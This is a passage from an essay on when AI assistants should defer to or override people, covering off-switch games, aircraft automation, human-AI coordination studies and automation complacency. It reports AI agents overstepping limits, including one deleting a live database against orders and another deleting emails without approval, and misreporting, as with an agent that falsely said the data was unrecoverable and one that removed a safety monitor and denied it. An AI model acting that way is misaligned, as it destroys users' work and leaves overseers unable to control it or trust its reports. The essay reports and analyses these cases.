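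The machine may also misunderstand the answer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant that may book its user an expensive hotel. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. Asking is no longer the better choice if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, more than about 1.2 percent of the time. Neth adds that a machine designed to be especially wary of worst cases may avoid asking because the answer could mislead it.

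*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines mistakes in the machine's code. In its example, there is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the machine treats a loss of 50 as a large gain. The person can order it to shut down, but the faulty machine ignores the order because it calculates that stopping would gain nothing. This loss occurs in 5 percent of cases and lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the highest value the game can yield. If the machine must stop when told to, whatever it calculates, the person has a strategy worth 0.9.

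A stop command works best if it doesn't depend on the machine's estimate of what the person wants. Carey recommends a small piece of code that engineers can check separately, but warns that this isn't enough if the machine can avoid situations where the person can press the stop button.

So far, the person has known everything relevant about the act. In Garber, Subramani and colleagues' *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), each side knows something the other doesn't. A person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant doesn't, but it knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely:

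| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the person can base her decision only on which version she has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she approves. This strategy averages 1 overall. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. Legacy code then gives +3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0, and modern code gives 0 on 1.0, where she refuses, and +5 on 2.0. The average is 1.75. So a helpful assistant may do better by sometimes bypassing the person, even if she is perfectly rational.

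But the assistant could tell her which code it has. She would then approve only the two good combinations, which is worth 2, more than either of the other strategies. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed, the person can make the decision without any loss. Passing on only part of it can make it optimal for the assistant to defer less. When an agent knows something Ruth doesn't, such as that the last direct train is about to sell out, it should usually tell her before it considers acting for her.

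Even a perfect estimate of someone's wishes doesn't settle who is entitled to decide. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that a mandate to act for someone is more than an inferred preference. A friend may be right that Ruth would enjoy the party, but that doesn't entitle the friend to buy a ticket with her card. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) notes that a machine can accept every correction and still do harm, or do good while ignoring corrections. Designers therefore have to check both its response to correction and its effects.

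### Two aircraft systems that take control

Aviation has well-documented cases of machines overruling trained people. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's large engines, mounted further forward, tended to push its nose up when it was already climbing steeply. When a sensor showed the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

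On 29 October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor feeding MCAS, an automated flight-control system, read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air flight 610. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain kept raising it with a switch on his control column. Each correction stopped MCAS, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and 157 people died.

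The Lion Air pilots had a switch that cut power to the tail motor. The crew who flew the same aircraft the evening before had the same fault, used the switch and landed safely. But the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS, so a crew had to work out what was moving the tail while several alarms were going off. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Boeing in 2019 for assuming that pilots would respond correctly without testing how those alarms affected them. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

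In the terms of the off-switch game, MCAS treated the sensor reading as certain and the captain's commands as no evidence. More than 20 corrections by a trained pilot should have counted heavily against one sensor's reading.

The F-16 fighter's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control more forcefully. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright, pulls up hard and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out during a hard turn, and his F-16 dived. The system pulled it up while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The US Air Force introduced the system in 2014, and it had saved at least seven pilots by the middle of 2019.

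Both systems predict a danger and assume that the pilot doesn't want to crash, which is nearly always true. They don't try to infer what the pilot wants to do. They can be wrong about whether the danger is real and whether the pilot is already dealing with it.

The F-16 system reduces both risks by waiting. Ten seconds before impact, a steep dive may be part of an attack, so the pilot's failure to pull up is weak evidence of a problem. By the last second or two, a pilot who was conscious and aware of the ground would have pulled up. At that point the danger is almost certain and the pilot is probably unable to respond, and under those conditions acting is the better choice in the off-switch game. A false alarm usually does no more than spoil a manoeuvre, and a conscious pilot can stop the recovery with a switch on the stick. The engineers also ranked avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's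 way above preventing collisions.

MCAS had none of these protections. It acted against pilots who were awake and giving commands, and a false alarm close to the ground could destroy the aircraft. The two systems do different jobs, so the comparison isn't exact, but Boeing's redesign added some similar protections. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's 2020 review, MCAS now compares both sensors and switches off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never more strongly than the pilot can counter by pulling back on the control column.

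Software agents seldom have such a good reason to act without an answer. Ruth is awake when she tells her agent "no", and it has all afternoon to ask whether she is sure.

### Software agents that exceeded their instructions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had repeatedly told the agent not to change anything without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the database, but he later did.

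In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described a similar failure with OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. She had asked it to suggest emails to delete and wait for her approval. It began deleting emails without waiting, and she couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it. She thought the size of her inbox had caused the agent to compress its record of the conversation and lose her instruction.

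OpenAI disclosed a more worrying case in October 2026. One of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

None of these agents is known to have inferred a person's deeper wishes and put them above an order. In Yue's case, the agent seems to have lost the order. The theory therefore looks somewhat optimistic, because it assumes that the machine retains what the person said. The case also strengthens Carey's argument for a separate stop mechanism, which would have let Yue stop the agent without having to run to it.

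Developers have published a few figures on how often this happens. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, from January 2025, describes tests of an early agent that used a web browser. In 100 typical tasks without safeguards, it made 13 mistakes that could have caused the user some trouble. Five were serious or hard to undo, such as emailing the wrong person. In a separate set of 607 tasks involving risky actions, the agent asked for confirmation 92 percent of the time. At that rate, an agent that takes one risky action a day would fail to ask about twice a month.

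OpenAI also tests whether its coding agents avoid destroying a user's work, for instance by reversing changes the user made while the agent was running. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 on this test, up from 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex, according to the model's February 2026 system card. Newer models may score higher, but they also have more ways to cause damage, so a higher score on a fixed test doesn't necessarily mean less harm to users.

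### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. Constantin summarises this value as grasping what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. On its own, this value could justify buying Ruth's ticket.

OpenAI's Model Spec fairly clearly rules out overriding a person's command on the basis of a prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think about it, but it should not act as though the user had already reached the conclusion it predicts. Ruth's agent could therefore remind her of the wedding, but if she still says no, it shouldn't buy the ticket. The model also may not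 get around a prohibition by delegating the task to another agent.

A user's instruction is not always final. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz notes that users can now override the rule about controlling side effects, which they previously couldn't change. This gives users more control, but also lets them remove a protection against an agent doing more than they expected.

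*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) tells Anthropic's model, Claude, to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks it to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. If Claude isn't willing to do what someone asked, it shouldn't quietly do something else instead. During long tasks it should look for ways to keep working without constant questions, such as making its choices easy to reverse, but it should be especially ready to pause before a destructive action. The constitution also warns Claude to be careful about concluding that an instruction or safeguard doesn't apply to the case at hand, which is usually what an agent has concluded when it talks itself into overriding someone.

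Both companies allow a model to use its predictions to fill gaps in an instruction, raise a concern or ask a question, but generally not to replace an instruction with something it thinks the user would prefer. This is close to Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of obedience. The documents differ more in method. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as a set of rules and Anthropic's as more concerned with character. A firm rule can stop an overconfident model from overriding an instruction, but only if the model follows the rule, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

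Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. It would be a hard case if Ruth had told her agent in September, "Get me to Dad's party, even if I try to back out," and then said no in November. The agent would have to choose between two of her own instructions, rather than between a command and a prediction. If it always followed the latest instruction, she couldn't bind herself in advance, but if it always followed the earlier one, it would ignore anything she had learned since. The agent could avoid much of the difficulty by asking her in September what would be a good enough reason to stay at home.

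## Working with a person the system has never met

By November, Ruth's agent has months of her email and travel to learn from. On its first day it had none, but it still had to fit in with the way she works. Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner the system never met in training, without any practice together. They mostly study it in games where both players know the goal and only the partner is unfamiliar. These games are useful here because an assistant may know exactly what a person wants to achieve and still override how she has chosen to do it.

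### Why self-play produces private conventions

The usual test is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both players the same reward, usually 20 points. The players can't speak, so each has to judge from the other's movements who will fetch the next onion and who will step aside.

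The simplest way to train an agent for this game is self-play, in which it plays with copies of itself millions of times and learns to repeat whatever scored well. Self-play produced programs that beat the best human players at Go. It suits Go because the copies are opponents, so each one gains by finding the other's weaknesses. In this game the copies are partners, so they don't gain by exposing each other's weaknesses, and they can score very well with a habit that nobody else shares.

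Suppose two agents meet in a narrow corridor. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they bump into each other. Two copies that always keep left score 1 every time, so training doesn't push them to learn anything else. A second training run may just as easily produce a pair that always keeps right. If an agent from the first pair meets one from the second, they score 0, although each is doing what scored 1 in its own training.

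Larger groups of agents have more conventions to disagree about. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal. The agents can divide the goals among themselves in 24 ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with copies of themselves and 77 with agents from other training runs.

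Similar habits form in Overcooked. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central block of counters. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) compared self-play agents from separate training runs when each stood in the same corner with an onion. Some tended to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. Kang and colleagues' self-play agents scored 287 in this kitchen with copies of themselves and 41 with agents from other runs.

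In Forced Coordination, where a counter separates the cooks and neither can make soup alone, the scores were 200 and 10. But the gap depends a lot on the details of training. *OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 199 and 138 in the same kitchen.

A person also brings habits formed elsewhere. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced Overcooked as a test and showed how much these habits matter. Self-play agents did much worse with people than with copies of themselves. The researchers then recorded people playing together, trained a model to imitate them, and trained a new agent with that model as its partner. The new agent worked better with people than the self-play agents had.

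Collecting recordings of people is slow and expensive. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the recordings with a varied group of artificial partners. They trained several self-play agents separately and saved three copies of each: untrained, half trained and fully trained. A final agent then learned to play with all of these copies, a method called Fictitious Co-Play. People scored higher with this agent than with the alternatives, and they preferred it. Much of the later research is about better ways to vary the partners.

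### When a good score comes with a disliked partner

In Strouse and colleagues' study, people liked the partner they scored well with. The result was different in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints. A good hint therefore has to convey more than its literal meaning, which works only if both players interpret it the same way.

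In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play with two agents, one that followed rules written by programmers and one that had learned through a form of self-play designed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The scores did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent and generally had a poor opinion of the learned one. The most likely reason is that they could see why the rule-based agent gave a hint.

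Experiments in Overcooked have since produced similar gaps. In *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), 36 people played with four agents. Two agents averaged 51 and 53 points, a difference worth a tenth of a soup, but people rated collaboration with them at 2.0 and 3.4.

Aroca-Ouellette, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2025), in *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions*, noticed that people rated agents trained with an imitation of human players higher than agents trained by Strouse and colleagues' method, although the former generally scored lower. Different groups, of 47 and 24 people, rated the two kinds of agent, so this comparison is only suggestive. If the difference is real, training with human-like partners makes an agent more pleasant to work with in ways the score doesn't measure.

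### Contributions that go unanswered

A team's score also may not show who did the work. If an agent plays badly, a person may make up for it by doing more of the cooking. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often one player's action enabled the other's.

They describe each action by its preconditions, which are the facts that must be true before a player can take it, and its effects, which are the facts it makes true. Suppose a woman playing the game puts an onion on the middle counter. The effect is that there is an onion on the counter, which is also the precondition for picking one up from there. If the agent then picks it up, the two actions are interdependent:

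effects of her action ⊆ preconditions of the agent's action

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. In this pair of actions, the woman is the giver and the agent is the receiver.

An exchange must meet two more conditions to count as constructive. First, the onion has to end up contributing to the goal, in this case a soup. Second, the woman can't later get the same onion back unchanged, and the agent can't have held it in that state before. Two players who hand an onion back and forth all game would have no constructive exchanges.

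Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, five of whom took part in a pilot. The students played in two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, with agents trained by four methods, including Fictitious Co-Play (FCP). In Counter Circuit, each cook could make soup alone by walking around a long counter, but passing onions across it saved the walk. The researchers counted an exchange as started when a player did something the other could build on, such as putting down an onion, and as unanswered if the other player didn't build on it.

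| Agent | Exchanges started by people that the agent left unanswered: cooperation optional | Same: cooperation required | Constructive exchanges per game: optional | Same: required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 70% | 38% | 1.9 | 11.4 |
| HSP | 81% | 41% | 1.4 | 12.1 |
| MEP | 82% | 40% | 0.9 | 8.7 |
| FCP | 98% | 37% | 1.0 | 7.1 |

When cooperation was optional, the agents mostly ignored the person's onions. The score was a poor indicator of this, because its correlation with the number of constructive exchanges was only 0.19 in the kitchen where cooperation was optional, compared with 0.81 where it was required.

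The layout of the kitchen practically guarantees the higher correlation. In Forced Coordination, every soup requires someone to pass three onions and a dish across the counter. At 20 points a soup, the average scores work out to almost exactly four constructive exchanges per soup. The low correlation is more informative, because it shows that when an agent can do the job alone, a good result is very weak evidence that it worked with the person.

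The figures for people probably include some cases where putting down an onion wasn't an invitation. The woman may just want her hands free to fetch a dish, and she may come back for the onion herself. But Biswas and colleagues also paired the agents with a scripted cook whose fixed strategy was to supply onions on the counter for its partner to use. The agents still left 76 to 100 percent of these exchanges unanswered. Two of the four never responded, and their teams delivered no soups.

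An assistant can override a person by ignoring their contribution, which leaves no room for their own part in the task. Someone who feels a robot arm pulling against the joystick can push back, but if an agent in a cooking game walks past the onion a player offers, she has nothing to push against or stop. She can keep offering onions or adapt to the agent's way of cooking, and the score may even improve if she adapts.

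The same thing could happen to Ruth when she needs a hotel. Suppose she saves three she likes in a shared note, but her agent, asked to find somewhere to stay, searches from scratch and recommends a fourth. The agent hasn't disobeyed her, and its log contains no forbidden action. An approval step would show her the fourth hotel, but not that the agent never opened her note. To detect this, somebody would have to track what happened to Ruth's contributions, roughly as Biswas and colleagues did with onions.

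They also tried to train the problem away by rewarding agents for constructive exchanges:

reward = task score + 0.3 × constructive exchanges

Agents trained this way had more constructive exchanges, and their task scores stayed about the same. The researchers haven't reported testing these agents with people. An agent with this reward might learn to route work through the person unnecessarily, for instance by leaving an onion on the counter instead of putting it straight in the pot. The measure of whether two people's work fits together doesn't capture whether either of them wanted to work that way.

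### Partners that people could adjust

An agent that can't tell how a stranger likes to work could let them set its behaviour. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, built such an agent for Overcooked. In training, it earned points for each soup plus a bonus or penalty for doing particular jobs itself:

reward = soups delivered + w₁ × (dishes filled or delivered by the agent) + w₂ × (onions put in a pot by the agent)

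This is slightly simplified, since filling and delivering had separate weights during training. The weights changed at random between rounds, and the agent received them as input, so it learned to behave differently for different weights. Later, a person could set each weight to "discourage" (−1), "neutral" (0) or "encourage" (1).

In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent on neutral settings and with an ordinary self-play agent. They scored higher with the new agent and preferred it in four of the five kitchens. Practising under many weights had given it some of the benefits of practising with many partners.

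The main experiment had 116 participants. In each of two kitchens, every participant played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with one whose settings they could see but not change, and three with one whose settings were hidden. The partner was the same agent every time. After each round, participants rated their partner on 21-point scales. The table shows how much each condition changed the ratings in a statistical model that holds the score, kitchen and settings constant.

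| Compared with a partner whose settings were hidden | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person could see the settings | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
| The person chose the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| For scale: one more soup delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

People rated the partner as more predictable when they could see the settings, but the effects of seeing them on the other two ratings were small enough to be due to chance. Choosing the settings raised all three ratings, and it increased people's enjoyment slightly more than delivering another soup did. Explaining what an agent will do therefore doesn't fully replace letting people decide what it does.

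People also minded more when a partner departed from settings they had chosen themselves. When participants rated the partner one step higher on how well it followed its settings, their enjoyment was 0.57 steps higher if the settings were fixed and 0.73 steps higher if they had chosen the settings. An unreliable control may therefore annoy people more than no control, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

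Before the tenth round in each kitchen, participants picked a partner. With scores held constant, the researchers' model predicts that most people would choose the adjustable partner in every kitchen. This agrees with the higher ratings people gave to imagined household robots they had taught themselves. It is stronger evidence because the kitchen participants had tried all the alternatives.

The settings people chose for that last round are harder to interpret. In three kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other combinations scored as well or better. In Counter Circuit, they were split between this arrangement and encouraging both jobs. In Forced Coordination, the vast majority encouraged everything, which made sense because only the agent could reach the pots. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret the choice to encourage only one job as a preference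 for predictability, since a partner that does only one job is easier to anticipate.

That is plausible, but after so few rounds the participants may not have known which settings scored best, or they may have wanted a job of their own. Someone who likes delivering soup has a good reason to discourage her partner from doing it, even if the pair then delivers fewer soups. Participants could have chosen the same settings for any of these reasons.

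The experiment also suggests offering control before a task starts. Participants chose the settings before a round began and didn't have to think about them while cooking. In Collier and colleagues' study, people who had a dial for a robot arm mostly left it alone once they had started steering. Ruth is similarly more likely to tell her agent which jobs are hers on a quiet Sunday than in the middle of a busy afternoon.

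### Newer partners that adapt

Other researchers want the agent to adjust without being told. In 2025 and 2026, several groups tested such agents with people in the cooking game Overcooked. Each group reported better results than with older agents in at least some of the game's kitchens.

One approach is to look for the partners an agent plays badly with and give it more practice with them. This is harder than it sounds, because the easiest way to make an agent fail is to give it a partner that sabotages the cooking. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, avoided this by searching for partners with high regret:

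regret = partner's score with a copy of itself − partner's score with the agent

A partner that scores 100 with a copy of itself and 40 with the agent has a regret of 60, so the agent has something to learn from it. A partner that stands in a corner scores 0 with a copy of itself, so its regret can't be above 0 and the search doesn't select it. The partners also came from a model trained only on cooperative play. With 40 human players, the trained agent scored 38 percent higher than the previous best in a kitchen with two kinds of soup. It was not significantly better in the simpler Counter Circuit.

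Kang and colleagues instead trained artificial partners to avoid particular positions or situations, which forced each of them to find another way of working. Forty people then played 35 one-minute rounds each, with seven kinds of agent. Players blocked each other's moves least often per delivery when the agent had been trained with these partners. People also rated this agent highest for coordinating well with them.

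In Zhang and colleagues' study, 73 people played with six agents and rated how far they agreed with statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." The researchers' own agent had trained with varied partners in many randomly generated kitchens and had also learned to predict what would happen next, including its partner's movements. People rated it more adaptive, less frustrating and less often in the way than the other agents.

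This agent changed its behaviour according to how skilled its partner seemed. In one situation, two pots needed more onions. With a well-trained artificial partner, the agent put its onion in the nearest pot and left the partner to finish filling the other. With a poorly trained one, it walked to the pot that needed only one more, so that at least one soup would get cooked. Its estimates of people's skill loosely matched how experienced they said they were. A beginner might welcome this, but the agent has also stopped relying on them to do a share of the work, and nobody has told them why.

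The agent in Wang and colleagues' study adapts through practice, so it goes beyond zero-shot coordination. It starts with no record of its partner. After each round, it updates a record of the last five rounds, which it uses to choose its actions. With artificial partners, most of the improvement came within 15 rounds. When the partner suddenly changed style, the agent recovered within six rounds.

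The 36 human participants played eight consecutive rounds with each agent. They averaged 63.5 points with the adaptive one, about half a soup more than with the next best, and 18 of them chose it as the best partner. Yet they rated its adaptivity at 3.1, hardly above the 2.9 they gave an agent that did not carry a record from one round to the next. Perhaps eight rounds were too few for people to notice the adaptation. People also adapt to their partners, which makes it hard for them to tell who has adjusted to whom.

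Making an agent easier to understand may help as much as making it more adaptive. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues divided their agent into a part that chooses the next job, such as "put an onion in the pot", and a part that carries it out, because they reasoned that people think about cooking in the same units. People preferred this agent to an undivided one trained with the same partners in 58 percent of comparisons in a group of 47 people and 65 percent in a group of 24. Both groups also found it significantly more understandable.

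In most of these studies, the researchers compared their own new agent with versions of older agents that they had trained themselves, so the rankings may somewhat favour the new agents. The ratings also don't measure the problem that Biswas and colleagues found. Asking people whether an agent got in their way measures obstruction, so an agent that stayed on its own side of the kitchen and ignored every onion its partner offered could score very well on that question and on collisions.

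### What a cooking game leaves out

Gessler and colleagues argue that Overcooked is a poor test of coordination. They think agents mostly fail with strangers because they end up in situations they never encountered in training. For example, when a human player left dishes on several counters, some agents stood in a corner or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had learned every step needed to make more soup.

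To test this explanation, they let separately trained agents play together and saved snapshots of the games. Each agent then continued its self-play training from those snapshots. This made it familiar with the situations that strangers cause, but because it never trained with a stranger, it had no chance to agree on conventions with one.

| Kitchen | Score with a copy, ordinary self-play | Score with strangers, ordinary self-play | Score with a copy, after training from snapshots | Score with strangers, after training from snapshots |
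|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

In the other two kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already did about as well with strangers as with copies. The snapshots almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination and more than halved it in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, where agents can disagree about which way to walk, 71 points of the original 118-point gap remained. So unfamiliar situations explain much of the failure in Overcooked, but probably not all of it.

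In the unanswered exchanges, then, an agent may ignore an onion on the counter because it rarely encountered one there in training, rather than because it has learned to work alone. The agent overrides the person in both cases, but more varied training might be enough to fix the first.

In Gessler and colleagues' version of the game, each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and in some layouts only one of them can see which soup to make. Self-play agents invented codes to share this information, such as placing a certain ingredient on the middle counter. In one layout they scored 154 with copies of themselves and −55 with unfamiliar partners. Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for serving the wrong soup. Training from snapshots raised the score with unfamiliar partners only to −17, and none of the other methods the researchers tested closed the gap either. All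 these results come from pairs of AI agents, so it is unclear how people would fare.

Hiding the recipe makes the game a little more like the work of a personal agent, which has to find out what someone else wants. But the recipe is fixed, and one player already knows it. Ruth may not have decided whether to go to the party when her brother's invitation arrives, while the players in these experiments were never unsure of their goal. In ordinary Overcooked, the agent doesn't have to infer the goal at all, so success there is no evidence that it could.

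Other differences make the game harder than Ruth's situation. She can tell her agent what she means, while the cooks could only move things around. Her agent also learned from a lot of human writing, which should have taught it many ordinary conventions that a self-play agent lacks. And most participants spent only a few minutes with each partner, too little time to form the habits and allowances that colleagues develop over months.

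The results about contributions and control carry over better than the scores because they don't depend on the goal being uncertain. Agents ignored people's onions even though both players wanted the same soup, and people valued choosing how to divide the work even when it earned them nothing extra. So on its first day, Ruth's agent could ask which jobs she wants to keep, as well as what she wants done. She might hand over the receipts and the train times but say she will answer her brother herself.

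## Moving tasks between person and machine so that the person can still take over

Suppose Ruth hands over her receipts and train times to the agent but keeps answering her brother herself. In January the agent starts filing her client lunches as private spending, with no visible change on her screen. To fix this, Ruth has to notice the mistake, work out when it started and sort the receipts herself until the agent works properly again. This would have been easy when she still did the job every week, but it may be hard after months of glancing at the results, for reasons psychologists described decades before AI agents existed.

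### Why watching is harder than doing

In the classic account, *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants and flight decks. She noticed that designers often automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. This usually includes taking over when the machine fails, which may be the hardest part of the job.

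Operators are badly prepared to take over, partly because they can't keep paying attention. Vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can watch a display for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can monitor the readings instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write down the readings was a traditional way to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

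An operator who controls a plant by hand keeps a mental picture of what it is doing and will do next. This picture takes time to build, and manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the plant before taking over. Someone who has to rescue an automated plant in a hurry starts without it. Researchers now call this picture situation awareness, and they call the poor takeover that results from losing it the out-of-the-loop problem. Operators also lose their manual skill, but that happens gradually, while they can lose track of a process within a single shift.

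Judging the machine's decisions is no easier, and Bainbridge called it "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check them.

Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heating controller responds to a leak by running the boiler harder, the room stays at 20 degrees until the boiler reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but mistakes by Ruth's agent are hard to notice because a wrongly filed lunch looks much like a correctly filed one.

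### Complacency

People tend to check a machine less when it has worked well for a long time. Researchers call this complacency when people check too little to catch failures. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, link complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice without properly weighing other evidence.

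In experiments by Manzey's group in Berlin, people looked after a simulated life-support system for a space capsule while an automatic aid diagnosed its faults. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21 percent of participants followed it in one experiment and 75 percent in another. Those who followed it generally hadn't checked every reading that would have exposed the mistake. The tendency was weaker among people who had seen the aid fail during training.

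Manzey and colleagues found that some people who looked at the readings discounted those that contradicted the aid, while others seemed to look at them without taking them in. So even if a record showed that Ruth had opened her agent's activity log, she might not have noticed what was in it.

"Complacency" sounds like a moral failing, but it makes sense to check a reliable machine less often. The danger is that people cut back too far. An experiment by Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, allows a rough calculation. Participants watched gauges while an automatic system corrected any large deviations. For one group, the system failed to correct 35 percent of the deviations, and people caught 90.9 percent of these failures. For another, it failed only 10 percent of the time, and people caught 79.6 percent. Out of every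 100 deviations, the number of failures that nobody caught was therefore:

Less reliable system: 35 × 0.091 = 3.2

More reliable system: 10 × 0.204 = 2.0

The more reliable system was still safer. It failed 71 percent less often, but people missed only 36 percent fewer failures. If they had been equally watchful with both systems, they would have missed 0.9 failures with the more reliable one instead of two.

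### Stages and levels of automation

How quickly people lose track also seems to depend on which part of the work the machine does. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a widely used scheme that divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. In Ruth's case, the agent could search timetables, work out which trains arrive in time for the party, choose the 18:05 and buy the ticket.

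Each stage can be automated at different levels. At the selection stage, the agent might list five trains, recommend one, or choose one unless Ruth objects. The degree of automation rises when a machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage.

In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 1 if a measure always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

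| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally helped while it worked and hurt once it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The effect was much stronger in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also selected an action. In these, more automation correlated with better routine performance (τ = 0.68) and worse performance after a breakdown (τ = −0.90). Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions. To choose an action, they have to understand the situation,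 and they need the same understanding when the automation breaks down.

The advice is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of those six experiments seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group, whose members also worked on the meta-analysis. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. The method also used only rankings, so it can't show how much worse people performed. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning question whether such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, which in their view differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree.

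Other experiments give mixed results on whether it helps to leave more of the task to the person. In the flight simulation of *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than when the computer did everything. But Manzey and colleagues describe a 2002 experiment by Lorenz's group in which the most automated aid left people better prepared to take over. This aid repaired faults unless the person vetoed the repair, and people spent more time checking its diagnoses than those of an aid that only made recommendations.

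The two aids in Lorenz's experiment put people under different time pressure, so the result is hard to interpret. Still, it suggests that people stay prepared to take over by working out for themselves what is going on. Choosing the action usually forces them to do this, but seriously considering whether to veto the machine's choice might too.

### What can trigger a shift

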